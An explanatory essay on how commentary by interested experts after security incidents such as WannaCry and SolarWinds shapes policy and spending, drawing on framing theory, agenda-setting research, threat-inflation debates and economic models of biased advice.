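# How commentary by interested experts after security incidents shapes policy and spending

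## Who explains a security incident, and what they stand to gain

Post-incident commentary is the public explanation of a security incident in the weeks and months after it, through press quotes, technical reports, open letters and testimony to legislatures. Much of it comes from interested experts, meaning people or organisations with relevant knowledge who stand to gain or lose depending on which explanation others accept. They include the company that sells a defence against the attack, the company whose software failed, the agency hoping for a larger budget and the campaigner with a bill to pass. Large incidents tend to lead to new rules and spending, which depend on somebody's account of what went wrong.

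Most of the evidence on how much such accounts matter comes from three incidents. In May 2017, WannaCry, a self-spreading program, locked the files on some 300,000 computers, including some in British hospitals, and demanded payment to unlock them. In the SolarWinds campaign, revealed in December 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to a popular network-management program and broke into about nine US agencies and a hundred companies, by the White House's count. Log4j is a free logging component used in a vast number of programs. In December 2021, its volunteer maintainers had to repair a flaw that let outsiders run code on a machine by sending it a line of text.

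### Conflicts of interest and frames

A speaker has a conflict of interest when what they stand to gain could make their account less accurate. Medicine has developed this idea most fully. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or recognition, will unduly influence judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. By this definition, a conflict exists even if the secondary interest never influences anyone's judgment. The chapter explains that policies do not examine motives because outsiders can rarely establish them, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Telling people to judge the claim on its merits is not enough either, because many who depend on it cannot do so, and those who can may finish only after the damage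 is done.

Most of this also applies to a security incident, where a hospital manager may have to act within days. The exception is the professional duty that makes the patient's welfare a doctor's primary interest. A vendor (a company that sells security products, or the software or service that failed) owes no comparable duty to a newspaper reader, though readers who see an executive described as an "expert" may assume that it does.

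A frame is an account of an incident that selects a cause, a culprit and a remedy. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that frames define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass moral judgment and suggest remedies, and stressed that what they omit can matter as much as what they include. *Learning from safety science* (Ebert et al., 2023) describes the link between diagnosis and remedy as "what you find is what you fix." After a break-in that began with a stolen password, for example, one commentator blames the employee who gave it away and recommends training. Another blames a login system that required only a password, and a third blames the lack of anyone watching the network. All three can be right, but each account leads to a different purchase.

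Security incidents leave more room for competing explanations than incidents in some other fields. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021), the report of a Harvard workshop with more than 70 experts, contrasts security with aviation, where investigators expect a crash to have several contributing factors. Security professionals often look for a single cause, so they are receptive to commentators who offer one.

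### The usual speakers

| Speaker | What it knows first-hand | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Security vendor | Attack data from customers' machines | Sales; reputation, if its product missed the attack |
| Consultant or incident-response firm | The victim's systems, from the clean-up | Further work; commissions on products |
| Maker of the failed product | Design, code and history of repairs | Liability, reputation, the rules it must follow |
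| Victim | Events on its own network | Lawsuits, fines, customers' trust |
| Insurer | Claims and costs across many victims | Smaller payouts, more policies sold |
| Official | Intelligence and compulsory reports | Budget, powers, blame for earlier failures |
| AI developer | Logs and internal tests of its models | Liability, reputation, a law that suits it |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Its own tests of AI models | Access to models, donations, standing |
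| Campaigner | Sometimes specialist research, often little | A favoured law, supporters, funds |

The sales interest is the easiest to see. Four days after WannaCry began, the trade site Information Security Buzz printed comments from executives of nine firms. FalconStor, which sells data-recovery software, urged organisations to deploy a disaster recovery system quickly. Commvault and CTERA, which sell backup products, recommended backing up data. Corero sells protection against denial-of-service attacks, which knock systems offline with unwanted traffic. Its vice-president warned that such attacks often precede ransomware, but conceded that nobody had confirmed a link to WannaCry.

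The three backup firms gave sound advice, since having a recent copy of the files removes most of the pressure to pay a ransom. Corero's comment was irrelevant because WannaCry spread between machines through a flaw in Windows and needed no such cover. All four firms had the same kind of interest, but their claims differed greatly in value. Executives at two other firms, Alert Logic and Cylance, talked mostly about how intelligence agencies handle secret software flaws, a subject on which they had nothing obvious to sell.

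Vendors dislike the suggestion that they profit from disasters. Ten days after WannaCry, Cher (2017) raised it with marketing staff at FireEye, RSA and Ixia in *Jumping on the bandwagon, yay or nay for cyber security brands?*, and all three described their work as guidance or education. But Ixia's head of marketing for Asia Pacific also said that major attacks increase leads and deals over the following 6 to 12 months and make potential customers more receptive.

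Victims have the opposite problem, because an accurate account may cost them money. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*, a law firm's briefing, describes a sharp rise in lawsuits after data breaches since 2020 and suggests a Californian privacy law as the cause. That law lets each affected resident claim $100 to $750, so a breach that exposed a million Californians could in principle cost $100 million to $750 million. It is no surprise that the first call from a breached firm increasingly goes to a lawyer, as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022) observed in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?*

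For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 lawyers, insurers, incident responders and others about what happens after a security incident. Most of the lawyers discouraged formal written reports because plaintiffs can use a list of recommended repairs as a list of failings. One responder estimated that clients' lawyers request a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. Another described a long dispute over whether a report could state that a server was vulnerable. The lawyers described much of this practice themselves, so the evidence for it does not rest only on responders' complaints.

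The same interviews showed what two less vocal groups, response firms and insurers, stand to gain. Some response firms install detection software for the investigation and collect a sales fee when the victim keeps it. Insurers choose many of the lawyers and negotiate the responders' fees down, typically by about 30 percent. Insurers mostly accept the lack of written reports because it limits what they may have to pay out. One of the largest US cyber insurers sees a forensic report in fewer than 5 percent of claims, so even an organization with records of thousands of incidents may know little about their causes.

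Makers of failed products can have political aims as well as legal worries. In *Assembling Publics*, Liebetrau and Monsees (2023) studied Microsoft's campaigns for international agreements on state conduct online, including a proposed "Digital Geneva Convention". They argue that Microsoft cast doubt on the state as a protector of citizens and presented technology companies as legitimate "first responders". Treating government hacking as the problem also leaves less room to blame flawed software.

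Public and nonprofit speakers need the same scrutiny. A regulator that explains an incident may be explaining its own lapse. Knake and colleagues noted that this is partly why the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, is separate from the aviation regulator. When an AI agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal, causes an incident, its developer made the failed product and is often the only one with the logs. Nonprofit evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous behaviour, have no product to protect, but they depend on developers for access and on donors who give because they believe the danger is real. Researchers also have causes. Knake had recommended an investigation board for cyber incidents in 2016 and testified to Congress on the subject in 2019, before co-writing the workshop report that called one necessary.

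### Why interest and knowledge go together

The interested parties in the table are hard to ignore because neutral experts usually lack the data. FireEye, a security company, found the SolarWinds campaign when its staff looked into a failed attempt to add a device to an employee's login. More than 100 of its people then worked on the case almost around the clock, with tools and records that few others had. FireEye was a vendor and a victim as well as the discoverer. As Knake and colleagues pointed out, it also had a "vested interest" in limiting what it shared, and it did not explain why its own tools had missed the intruders.

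Outsiders who rely on public information can badly misjudge an incident. At the Harvard workshop, one participant offered a peer-reviewed paper on the causes of five well-known breaches. Another participant, who had been an expert witness in lawsuits over one of the breaches, replied that the paper was incorrect and that the real facts were not public.

Regulators face the same shortage. *Beyond regulatory capture*, a paper on protecting the US power grid from cyberattack, observes that often only the regulated industry has the expert knowledge regulators need. Scholars usually call the resulting danger regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry instead of the public. The paper also argues that expertise is never neutral, because political processes help to form it. Even if that stronger claim is wrong, an official who wants to know how an attack worked will often have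 to ask someone with a stake in the answer.

### From the first quotes to the later findings

In the first days after an incident, few facts are known and reporters need quotes. Public-relations firms supply them. One such firm, Gregory Agency, advertises in *What top cybersecurity reporters want* that it placed its security clients in 900 stories in a year. In another of the agency's guides, *The best advice gifted by top cybersecurity journalists*, Mike Farrell of the news site Compiler called for a ban on canned quotes after news events and insisted that reporters do not use them. But some outlets do, as the nine WannaCry statements show. Breached organisations are another source of material. *An Exploratory Case Study on Data Breach Journalism* (2024) examined a site that has published about two very short articles a day since 2008, and found that it often relied on material from these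 organisations.

Technical reports follow within days or months, and officials give them more weight because they contain evidence. But these reports also reflect choices about what to emphasize. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) argues, for example, that Symantec's report on Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, promoted commercial and political interests, intentionally or not. Aanonsen criticizes the report's emphasis and does not dispute its account of the code.

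Hearings, purchases and rules follow the expert commentary. They came quickly after the SolarWinds breach. On 15 December 2020 Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, called in the *Washington Post* for a cyber version of the National Transportation Safety Board. Senator Mark Warner raised the idea at a hearing on 23 February 2021, and on 12 May President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), made up of officials and company experts, to review major incidents.

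Careful findings tend to come out after other accounts of an incident. The president's order gave the new board 90 days to report on SolarWinds, whereas NTSB investigations can take years. After intruders broke into the security company RSA in 2011, important facts about missed chances to stop them emerged only a decade later, when non-disclosure agreements expired. Buyers and legislators had acted on the earlier story long before then.

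Experts' comments reach policymakers through several channels. Officials read them in the press. Legislators call company executives as witnesses, and at the SolarWinds hearings FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, pointed to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a model. Some commentators already advise governments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ask the Experts* consulted three experts about the lessons of WannaCry; one, a McAfee scientist, advised Europol's cybercrime centre, and another, an Irish consultant, had advised the same centre and the European Commission. Others sit on official boards, as company experts did on the CSRB until its dismissal, which The CyberWire's *CISO Perspectives* (2025) called a regrettable loss of civilian expertise. Companies also answer consultations, help to write technical standards and lobby in private. Vendors can influence spending without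 an official channel by giving their explanations directly to customers.

### A four-part test of influence

A rule that resembles a vendor's advice may owe nothing to the vendor. Four conditions together make a reasonable case for influence.

1. The frame came before the measure. A comment made after officials had settled the matter cannot have shaped it.
2. The measure has a feature peculiar to that frame. A general promise to improve security fits every account of an incident, so it is evidence for none of them.
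3. A documented channel links the two, such as testimony, a citation or the record of a meeting.
4. No rival explanation does as well. The commonest rival is a rule that officials had already drafted.

The history of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) shows why rival explanations matter. A National Research Council report proposed something similar in 1991, and one author after another repeated the idea from 2006 onward. Someone who started reading in December 2020 would find only an op-ed, a hearing and a presidential order within five months, and might credit the op-ed for the board. SolarWinds and its commentators may explain why the board appeared in 2021, but not where the idea came from.

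This invented case meets every part of the test. In March, attackers enter a hospital group's network with a stolen password. Two days later, a firm that makes physical login keys, small devices that staff plug in to prove who they are, tells a newspaper that hospitals will stay exposed until every doctor carries one. In September, the health ministry orders hospitals to issue physical keys. The firm's comment came before the order, and the order requires the kind of remedy the firm sells, whereas a ministry worried about training or old software would have required something else. The ministry's explanatory note also cites testimony that the firm gave in May.

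How influential the firm looks depends on what a ministry draft from the previous November required. If the draft already required physical keys, the firm at most sped up the order. If it required only "a second login step", which a code sent by text message would satisfy, the firm can plausibly take credit for the narrower wording, but not for the whole order. Physical keys may well be good for hospitals, whoever prompted the order.

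The test will miss some influence, because private conversations often leave no record and an account of an incident shapes policy partly through what it leaves out. If the firm's account of the break-in had kept a rule on security staffing off the ministry's agenda, there would be no measure to examine.

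## Theories of how an interested account becomes policy

Political scientists have proposed several explanations of why governments act on one account of a disaster and ignore others. Few of these explanations give much weight to whether the account is accurate. Economists have studied the narrower question of how much a listener can learn from an expert who openly has a stake in the answer.

### Ready-made solutions and sudden events

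John Kingdon developed the best-known of the political theories in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing US officials, lobbyists and congressional staff. He described three largely separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, people compete to have their concerns recognised as problems. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years and without a crisis to prompt them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in public mood. Policy changes when somebody joins the three streams during a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity.

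Kingdon called the people who join solutions to problems policy entrepreneurs. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) writes that they tell a good story about the problem, have a solution ready and time their move well. Having a solution ready matters most after an incident. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, and that most windows of opportunity close unused.

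On this theory, whoever has a finished proposal when the incident happens is likely to prevail, even if others understand the incident better. That favours vendors, whose products are already priced and marketed, and agencies that already have an old bill drafted. It works against careful investigators, whose findings arrive after the window has closed. The Cyber Safety Review Board fits the pattern well, since people had been proposing something like it for three decades. If Kingdon was right, most measures that follow an incident are based on older drafts, and commentators will change the timing of policy more often than its content.

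Cairney also notes that the streams metaphor is flexible enough for scholars to apply almost anywhere, and that most apply it superficially. A theory that can describe any outcome after the fact is not much help in predicting one. Still, the forecast about older drafts is easy to check.

Thomas Birkland paid more attention to the events themselves. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the policy agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) also requires that the event be fairly rare, that its harm fall on a particular place or group, and that the public and policymakers learn of it at practically the same time. Birkland expected such events to help groups that had been losing the argument, because the events gave them vivid proof, and expected defenders of existing policy to play the events down. The standard example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil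 spill of 1989. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill liability for more than a decade, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. An event does little for a cause with no organised supporters. Engineers and seismologists were ready to press for new policy after earthquakes, but there was no comparable community for hurricanes.

Security incidents often fail Birkland's last condition. The discoverer of an intrusion, the maker of the failed product and their lawyers may know about it for days or weeks before anyone else. They can use that time to prepare the first public account, an advantage that an oil company does not have when its tanker runs aground.

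The evidence that disasters bring reform is weaker than either theory might suggest. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the floods, storms and other hazards that struck 85 countries between 2007 and 2011 with changes in their disaster policies up to 2015. Governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities. Sixty-three of the 85 reported improvement, but countries that had suffered more than usual improved no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less. Chile and Japan both had unusually deadly years, yet Chile's average score rose by 0.85 while Japan's hardly moved.

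Governments' ratings of their own work are a poor measure, and a flood has no attacker whose methods experts can argue about. Still, the study makes it seem unlikely that the size of an incident alone leads to new rules. Something else must explain the difference between countries like Chile and Japan. It could be how people interpreted the event, but it could equally be money, administrative capacity or an election.

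### Contests over cause and blame

Boin and 't Hart (2022), in *From crisis to reform?*, report that crises are neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change. They argue that much depends on a contest between frames, or interpretations of the crisis, whose winner "gets to select the pathway" that follows. One common frame blames outside forces, such as foreign powers or the weather, and stresses how little policymakers could have controlled. Its rival treats the crisis as a symptom of underlying problems and so calls for reform. Boin and 't Hart admit that the winner is hard to predict, because it depends on the quality of the frame, its fit with circumstances, the skill of the people promoting it and the audience. With so many factors, the theory can accommodate almost any result.

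*Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) draws on 15 cases in which officials and their critics fought over the meaning of a crisis. The parties first disagree about its importance. Some deny that anything unusual has happened, some see a threat to arrangements worth defending, and others see a chance to replace those arrangements. They then argue about who is to blame and whether policy should change. Winning one of these arguments does not guarantee winning the other. For example, a software company might persuade legislators that a foreign intelligence service was the culprit and still face new security rules.

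Deborah Stone goes furthest in saying which explanations win. Her *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprinted in 2022) sorts explanations into four kinds of causal story, by whether somebody acted on purpose and whether they meant the result. Maricopa Community Colleges' textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives natural disasters as an example of the accidental kind and companies that put profit before pollution control as an example of the intentional kind. The table applies all four kinds to a break-in at a hospital.

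| Causal story | Account of the break-in | Who answers for it | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | A freak flaw that nobody could have foreseen | Nobody | Help for the hospital |
| Mechanical | A self-spreading program did what its author built it to do, with nobody steering | The author, at a distance | Technical barriers between machines |
| Intentional | A foreign agency chose the target | The attacker | Sanctions, larger intelligence budgets |
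| Inadvertent | Managers postponed a repair and meant no harm | The hospital or its supplier | Security standards, liability |

People who want a new policy try to show that a problem was not an accident, while those who would be blamed try to show that it was. Stone thought a story about a problem's cause does better when its tellers are prominent and have access to the media, when it fits widely held values and the national mood, and when its remedy would not require a large transfer of wealth or power. Complicated stories do badly because they leave nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to start.

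If Stone was right, security incidents will lead to purchases and guidance much more readily than to liability, even where liability would do more good. Vendors have press offices and well-known executives, and advice to "buy better protection" takes nothing from anybody powerful. Making software companies pay for the damage their flaws cause would shift a great deal of money.

### The threat-inflation argument

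Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) accused US officials, contractors and commentators of inflating the threat of cyberattacks.

1. **The public evidence for the gravest warnings is weak.** A commission convened by a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, declared in 2008 that America was losing a hidden battle. It noted that outsiders probe Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day, which Brito and Watkins compare to trying doorknobs. In the bestseller *Cyber War* (2010), Richard Clarke and Robert Knake (later a co-author of the Harvard workshop report) described an attack that kills thousands of Americans after 15 minutes. Most of their checkable evidence concerned floods of traffic that had knocked websites offline.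 They also suggested that a computer worm had contributed to the North American blackout of 2003, although the official investigation had found that no malicious software was involved.

2. **Journalists and legislators repeat the warnings without checking them.** In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, on the word of anonymous officials, that foreign spies had penetrated the electricity grid. The chairwoman of a House subcommittee then quoted the article at a hearing.

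3. **Many who give or repeat the warnings would gain from the response.** Mike McConnell, a former head of the National Security Agency, told readers of the *Washington Post* that the country's power, water and transport were in jeopardy. He was by then a vice-president of Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the ten largest federal technology contractors. Politicians gained too. Communities in 18 states competed to host the military's new Cyber Command, and Maryland's governor expected it to bring more than 21,000 jobs.

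4. **Few people have a reason to object.** A contract is worth a lot to the company that wins it and costs each taxpayer almost nothing.

5. **The same combination has misled the country before.** Around 1960 the US Air Force, which wanted money for missiles, credited the Soviet Union with 500 to 1,000 long-range ones. The CIA's estimate was 50. Unfounded claims about Iraqi weapons later helped to start a war.

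Brito and Watkins conclude that Congress should require evidence the public can check, and proof that markets have failed to provide enough security, before it regulates the internet or spends more on protecting it.

The second premise is the best documented. A bill sponsored by Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe cited a warning from McConnell in its formal findings, a direct link between an interested expert and a legislative text, though Congress never passed the bill. The first premise is sound, but missing public evidence does not show that a danger is small. Proving that the threat was inflated would require a disinterested estimate to compare with the warnings, and Brito and Watkins had none. They mostly wrote that the threat "may" be inflated, which is the most their evidence allows. They also worked at the Mercatus Center, a research institute that generally prefers markets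 to regulation, so their own conclusion suited their employer's outlook.

*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, rejects the conclusion but accepts part of the third premise. The writer reluctantly agrees that big defence contractors had moved into the field and often cared more about revenue than about solving problems. But researchers had been discussing those problems long before the contractors arrived, so the contractors' profits are no reason to dismiss the warnings. The writer also disputes the evidence, arguing that a house whose doorknob rattles thousands of times a day is in a bad neighbourhood, and that attackers had verifiably struck infrastructure such as water systems, as well as websites. Even the 2003 blackout is relevant, in the writer's view, because an enemy could cause deliberately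 what overgrown trees and a chain of failures had caused by accident.

The reply is right that a profitable warning can be true, but it is less convincing on how to judge one. The writer argues that governments should rely on security experts just as they fund the CIA without anyone demanding a public count of foreign spies. But the dispute was about whether to rely on experts who profit from the answer, and the missile estimates show how badly secret expertise can go wrong. The argument from accidents shows that an attack is possible, but not how likely it is.

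Later events partly supported both sides. In December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, which showed that attacks on an electrical grid were possible. Power returned within hours, and nothing on the scale imagined in *Cyber War* followed.

### Three models of biased advice

Brito and Watkins want officials to discount what interested experts say, whereas the Princeton reply recommends trusting them. Economists have modeled positions between these two, assuming that the listener knows the speaker is biased and allows for it.

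Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the basic case in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The expert knows the truth, the listener cannot check it, and the expert can say anything without penalty. Suppose an incident's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and the right amount for a client to spend equals the severity. A consultant knows the severity but wants the client to spend 10 more. If the client believed exact figures, the consultant would add 10 to each. The client would learn to subtract 10, the consultant would start adding 20, and the figures would soon stop indicating the severity.

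A vaguer message can be credible. If the consultant says only "minor" for a severity below 30 or "serious" for one above, the client spends 15 after "minor" and 65 after "serious", the midpoints of the two ranges. At a severity of exactly 30, the consultant would like the client to spend 40, which is 25 away from both amounts. The consultant therefore prefers that the client spend 15 when the severity is below 30 and 65 when it is above, and has no reason to lie.

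In this model, bias makes the consultant's advice less detailed. The client still spends the correct amount on average, 50, but cannot tell a severity of 35 from one of 95. A larger bias removes more detail. If the consultant wants 20 extra, the line between the two words falls to 10, so nine in ten incidents are called "serious". At 25 extra, the words carry no information. Yet with a bias of 10, listening to the consultant still cuts the client's average squared error by about 63 percent compared with spending 50 every time, so a client who ignored the consultant because of the conflict of interest would make much worse decisions. These results assume that the client knows how large the bias is, and experiments suggest that real listeners often correct for it badly.

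Listeners can learn more from an interested expert when they can check what the expert says. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom considered a seller who may withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Suppose that a security product catches 90, 60, 30 or 0 percent of attacks in a standard test, and that each result is equally likely. A vendor that scored 90 publishes its result. Buyers then assume that a vendor that publishes nothing scored 60 or less, with an average of 30, so a vendor that scored 60 publishes too. The same reasoning leads a vendor that scored 30 to publish, and buyers can conclude that any product without a published score caught nothing.

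In practice, many companies keep quiet and do not suffer for it. Ronald Dye gave one reason in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Outsiders may not know whether the seller has the information. If only half of the vendors in the example have run the test, buyers should read silence as a score of about 35. Vendors that scored 30 or 0 can then hide among those that never ran it. The lawyers interviewed by Woods, Böhme and colleagues create similar uncertainty when they discourage written reports after a breach, because a company without a report can truthfully say that it has none to publish. Silence is more suspicious when someone certainly has the facts, as a company does when it holds the only logs, although the company may also be keeping details from other attackers.

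A listener who faces a biased expert can also consult a second one. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan worked out when this helps in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). In their model, two experts who both know the truth speak publicly in turn. If both want the decision to err in the same direction, the listener does no better than by hearing the less biased one alone, because neither has any reason to correct the other. If they lean in opposite directions, hearing both is better than hearing either alone, because one has a motive to object when the other exaggerates. Letting the first expert answer the objection may bring out the whole truth. Hearing both doesn't help, however, if one always wants the largest possible response and the other the smallest, because what they say does not depend on the facts.

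Two experts whose interests conflict on one question may share an interest on another. A vendor gains from calling a breach severe and the victim gains from calling it minor, so a reporter who quotes both may learn something about the damage. But if the vendor's product was among the victim's defences, both may gain from calling the attacker highly skilled, since that helps excuse the failure. Quoting both on that question would look balanced, but neither would have a reason to challenge the other.

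### Weighing one statement, and ten

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a biased statement should change a listener's mind. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. The figures below are invented for illustration.

In a hypothetical set of 100 incidents, 20 are severe. A neutral expert calls 90 percent of the severe incidents severe, but also wrongly calls 20 percent of the others severe. That produces 18 correct alarms and 16 false ones. An official who hears this expert call an incident severe should therefore put the probability that it is severe at 18 in 34, or about 53 percent, up from 20 percent.

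Suppose 20 of 100 incidents are severe, and a vendor raises the alarm for 95 percent of the severe ones and 70 percent of the rest. That makes 19 correct alarms and 56 false ones, so an official who hears the alarm should put the probability that the incident is severe at 19 in 75, or about 25 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.7, or roughly 1.4, compared with 4.5 for the neutral expert. The vendor catches slightly more severe incidents than the neutral expert, but its alarm is weak evidence because it would probably have raised one even if the incident were not severe.

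Now suppose the vendor says "not severe". It says this about only 1 of the 20 severe incidents and 24 of the 80 others, so the probability that the incident is severe drops to 1 in 25, or 4 percent. The neutral expert's "not severe" would have lowered it to nearly the same figure, 3 percent. This is why a statement against interest, a claim that would hurt the speaker if believed, deserves more weight than the same speaker's usual message. The official does have to be sure that the statement really is against the vendor's interest, because a vendor whose own product let the attackers in has a good reason to call the incident minor.

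Officials and reporters usually hear from several vendors at once, and then it matters a great deal where each of them got the information.

| What the official hears | Probability that the incident is severe |
|---|---|
| Ten vendors say "severe", each from its own separate evidence | 84% |
| Ten vendors say "severe", drawing on three separate investigations | 38% |
| Ten vendors say "severe", all repeating one source | 25% |
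| Nine vendors say "severe" and one says "not severe", each from its own evidence | 39% |

The 84 percent is compatible with Krishna and Morgan's result that a second expert with the same bias adds nothing, because their experts already know the whole truth. Here each vendor sees different evidence and can be mistaken. Ten companies that have each examined their own customers' machines are therefore worth hearing despite their shared interest, but if all ten have read the same blog post, they provide about as much evidence as one.

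It is hard to tell how many independent sources support a claim. Brito and Watkins recount that Tom Donahue, a senior CIA official, announced that a cyberattack had caused power cuts abroad. The *Wall Street Journal* cited the announcement, and Clarke and Knake relied on it when they wrote that hackers had blacked out part of Brazil in 2007. The television programme *60 Minutes* made the same claim about Brazil, citing unnamed intelligence sources who may have been drawing on the same information. An attentive reader could have counted three or four confirmations. The utility, Brazil's grid operator and its energy regulator each investigated and blamed the blackout on soot and dust on the insulators.

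There can also be fewer independent sceptics than there appear to be. Sean Lawson argues in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* that tales of digital collapse are unrealistic and encourage militarised and centralised policies. Brito and Watkins cite an early version of the essay, which the Mercatus Center had issued as a working paper. Lawson drew on separate evidence from military history and research on how people behave in disasters, so his essay adds some support to their argument, but less than a finding from a source with no connection to Mercatus would.

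## WannaCry: blame for old software, for patching and for the NSA

WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows file-sharing software. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, had probably known about the flaw for more than five years and had built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. Wheeler and Alderdice write in *Cyber Collateral* that the agency apparently warned Microsoft only when it suspected that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix, or patch, on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and on Friday 12 May the makers of WannaCry, probably North Koreans, used it to attack computers that still lacked the patch.

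WannaCry badly disrupted England's National Health Service (NHS), although the NHS was not a specific target. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and related services. WannaCry locked computers at 34 of them. Another 46 reported disruption, often because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that about 19,000 appointments were lost. The damage stopped growing that evening because Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic, had registered a web address that appeared in the program's code. The address turned out to be a kill switch, and any new copy of WannaCry that could reach it did not lock the victim's files.

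Commentators could blame the NSA for keeping the flaw secret, Microsoft for writing the faulty code, hospitals for not installing the patch, or antivirus products for missing the attack.

### Who blamed whom

On 14 May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published the company's account, *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), which compares the theft of the NSA's tool to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Smith wanted governments to report software flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling them. Microsoft had already proposed this remedy in February, three months before the incident, as part of its "Digital Geneva Convention". Smith also said that technology companies and their customers share responsibility for security. Two days later he told WGBH (2017) that Microsoft should make patching as easy as it could and that customers then had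 to install the patches.

Smith's post explains how Microsoft repaired the flaw, but not how the flaw got into Windows. Still, the history supports his complaint about the NSA. If the agency had reported the flaw when it found it, most computers would probably have had the patch years before 2017. But Microsoft had fixed the flaw two months before the attack, and a disclosure rule could not have helped anyone who ignored the fix.

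Other commentators blamed old software. That week Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, said the attack had targeted users of Windows XP, a system from 2001 that Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. One of its guests, the law professor Michael Greenberger, wanted governments to ban certain outdated software and make users certify that they had complied. The same concern could also bring consultants work. In *WannaCry, ten days on*, Bassill reported that clients with many XP machines were now pressing ahead with replacements they had been planning slowly for a year or more. He advised them to move fast on the most exposed systems "while the budget conversation is winnable".

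A related account blamed slow patching, whatever the age of the software. The Cipher Brief's *Don't Be Fooled by Blame Game* dismissed complaints about the NSA and Microsoft as a distraction from the victims' own failures. It noted that the US government's cyber response team had advised organisations in January to disable the service that WannaCry later used. Misha Govshteyn, co-founder of the security firm Alert Logic, suggested that governments might hold companies accountable for neglecting precautions, especially after warnings. Alert Logic issues such warnings, so a rule like that could bring it more business. But Govshteyn admitted to Dave (2017), in *They predicted the 'WannaCry' ransomware cyberattack, so how come few listened?*, that his firm had once raised an unnecessary alarm to win customers. This admission is more credible than the proposal he made alongside it, because it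 went against the firm's interests.

Sophos sold antivirus software to the NHS, and before the attack its website boasted that the "NHS is totally protected with Sophos". The Register's *Sophos waters down 'NHS is totally protected' by us boast* (2017) reported that by Monday the line had become "Sophos understands the security needs of the NHS". Sophos told The Register that at 15:58 UTC on the Friday, almost 5 p.m. in Britain, it had added detection for the samples it had missed. NHS England had declared a major incident an hour earlier.

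Sophos's chief executive, Kris Hagerman, emphasised that hospitals set their own budgets and choose their own operating systems and patching schedules, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *WannaCry Attack Is Good Business For Cyber Security Firms* (2017). He conceded that Sophos's basic antivirus product had not blocked WannaCry until hours after it struck. Sophos also said that a newer anti-ransomware product had protected the customers who had it, so the company's defence also advertised that product. Its share price rose that week.

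Other evidence supports Hagerman's argument. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor who studied the economics of security and had no antivirus product to defend, told Reuters that the negligent hospitals deserved punishment. The auditors found that every infected NHS organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported Windows, and that better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected them even so. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April.

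Yet hospitals' decisions poorly explain which of them WannaCry hit. The auditors found no clear relationship between infection and inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership, though those inspections had not looked at cybersecurity. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two regions, and NHS England thought this was partly because the attack had reached those regions before Hutchins found the kill switch. Some medical scanners ran Windows XP, and only their suppliers could update them.

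The auditors blamed the health department too, which none of these commentators had done. Inspectors had checked security at 88 trusts before the attack and failed all of them, but NHS Digital had no power to make them improve. The department had no formal way of knowing whether trusts had acted on its alerts.

### Which computers WannaCry infected

Evidence against the claim about Windows XP emerged within ten days. Costin Raiu, a research director at the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, told Computerworld that 98.4 percent of the WannaCry attacks its software had logged were on Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Kaspersky had seen fewer than a dozen cases on XP, and most of those seemed to come from researchers infecting their own machines.

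Kaspersky's figures count only attacks it blocked on its own customers' computers, and those customers may not be typical. Ars Technica noted that another firm, BitSight, had put Windows 7's share of infections at 67 percent. The gap is too wide to treat Kaspersky's 98.4 percent as a measurement of the whole outbreak.

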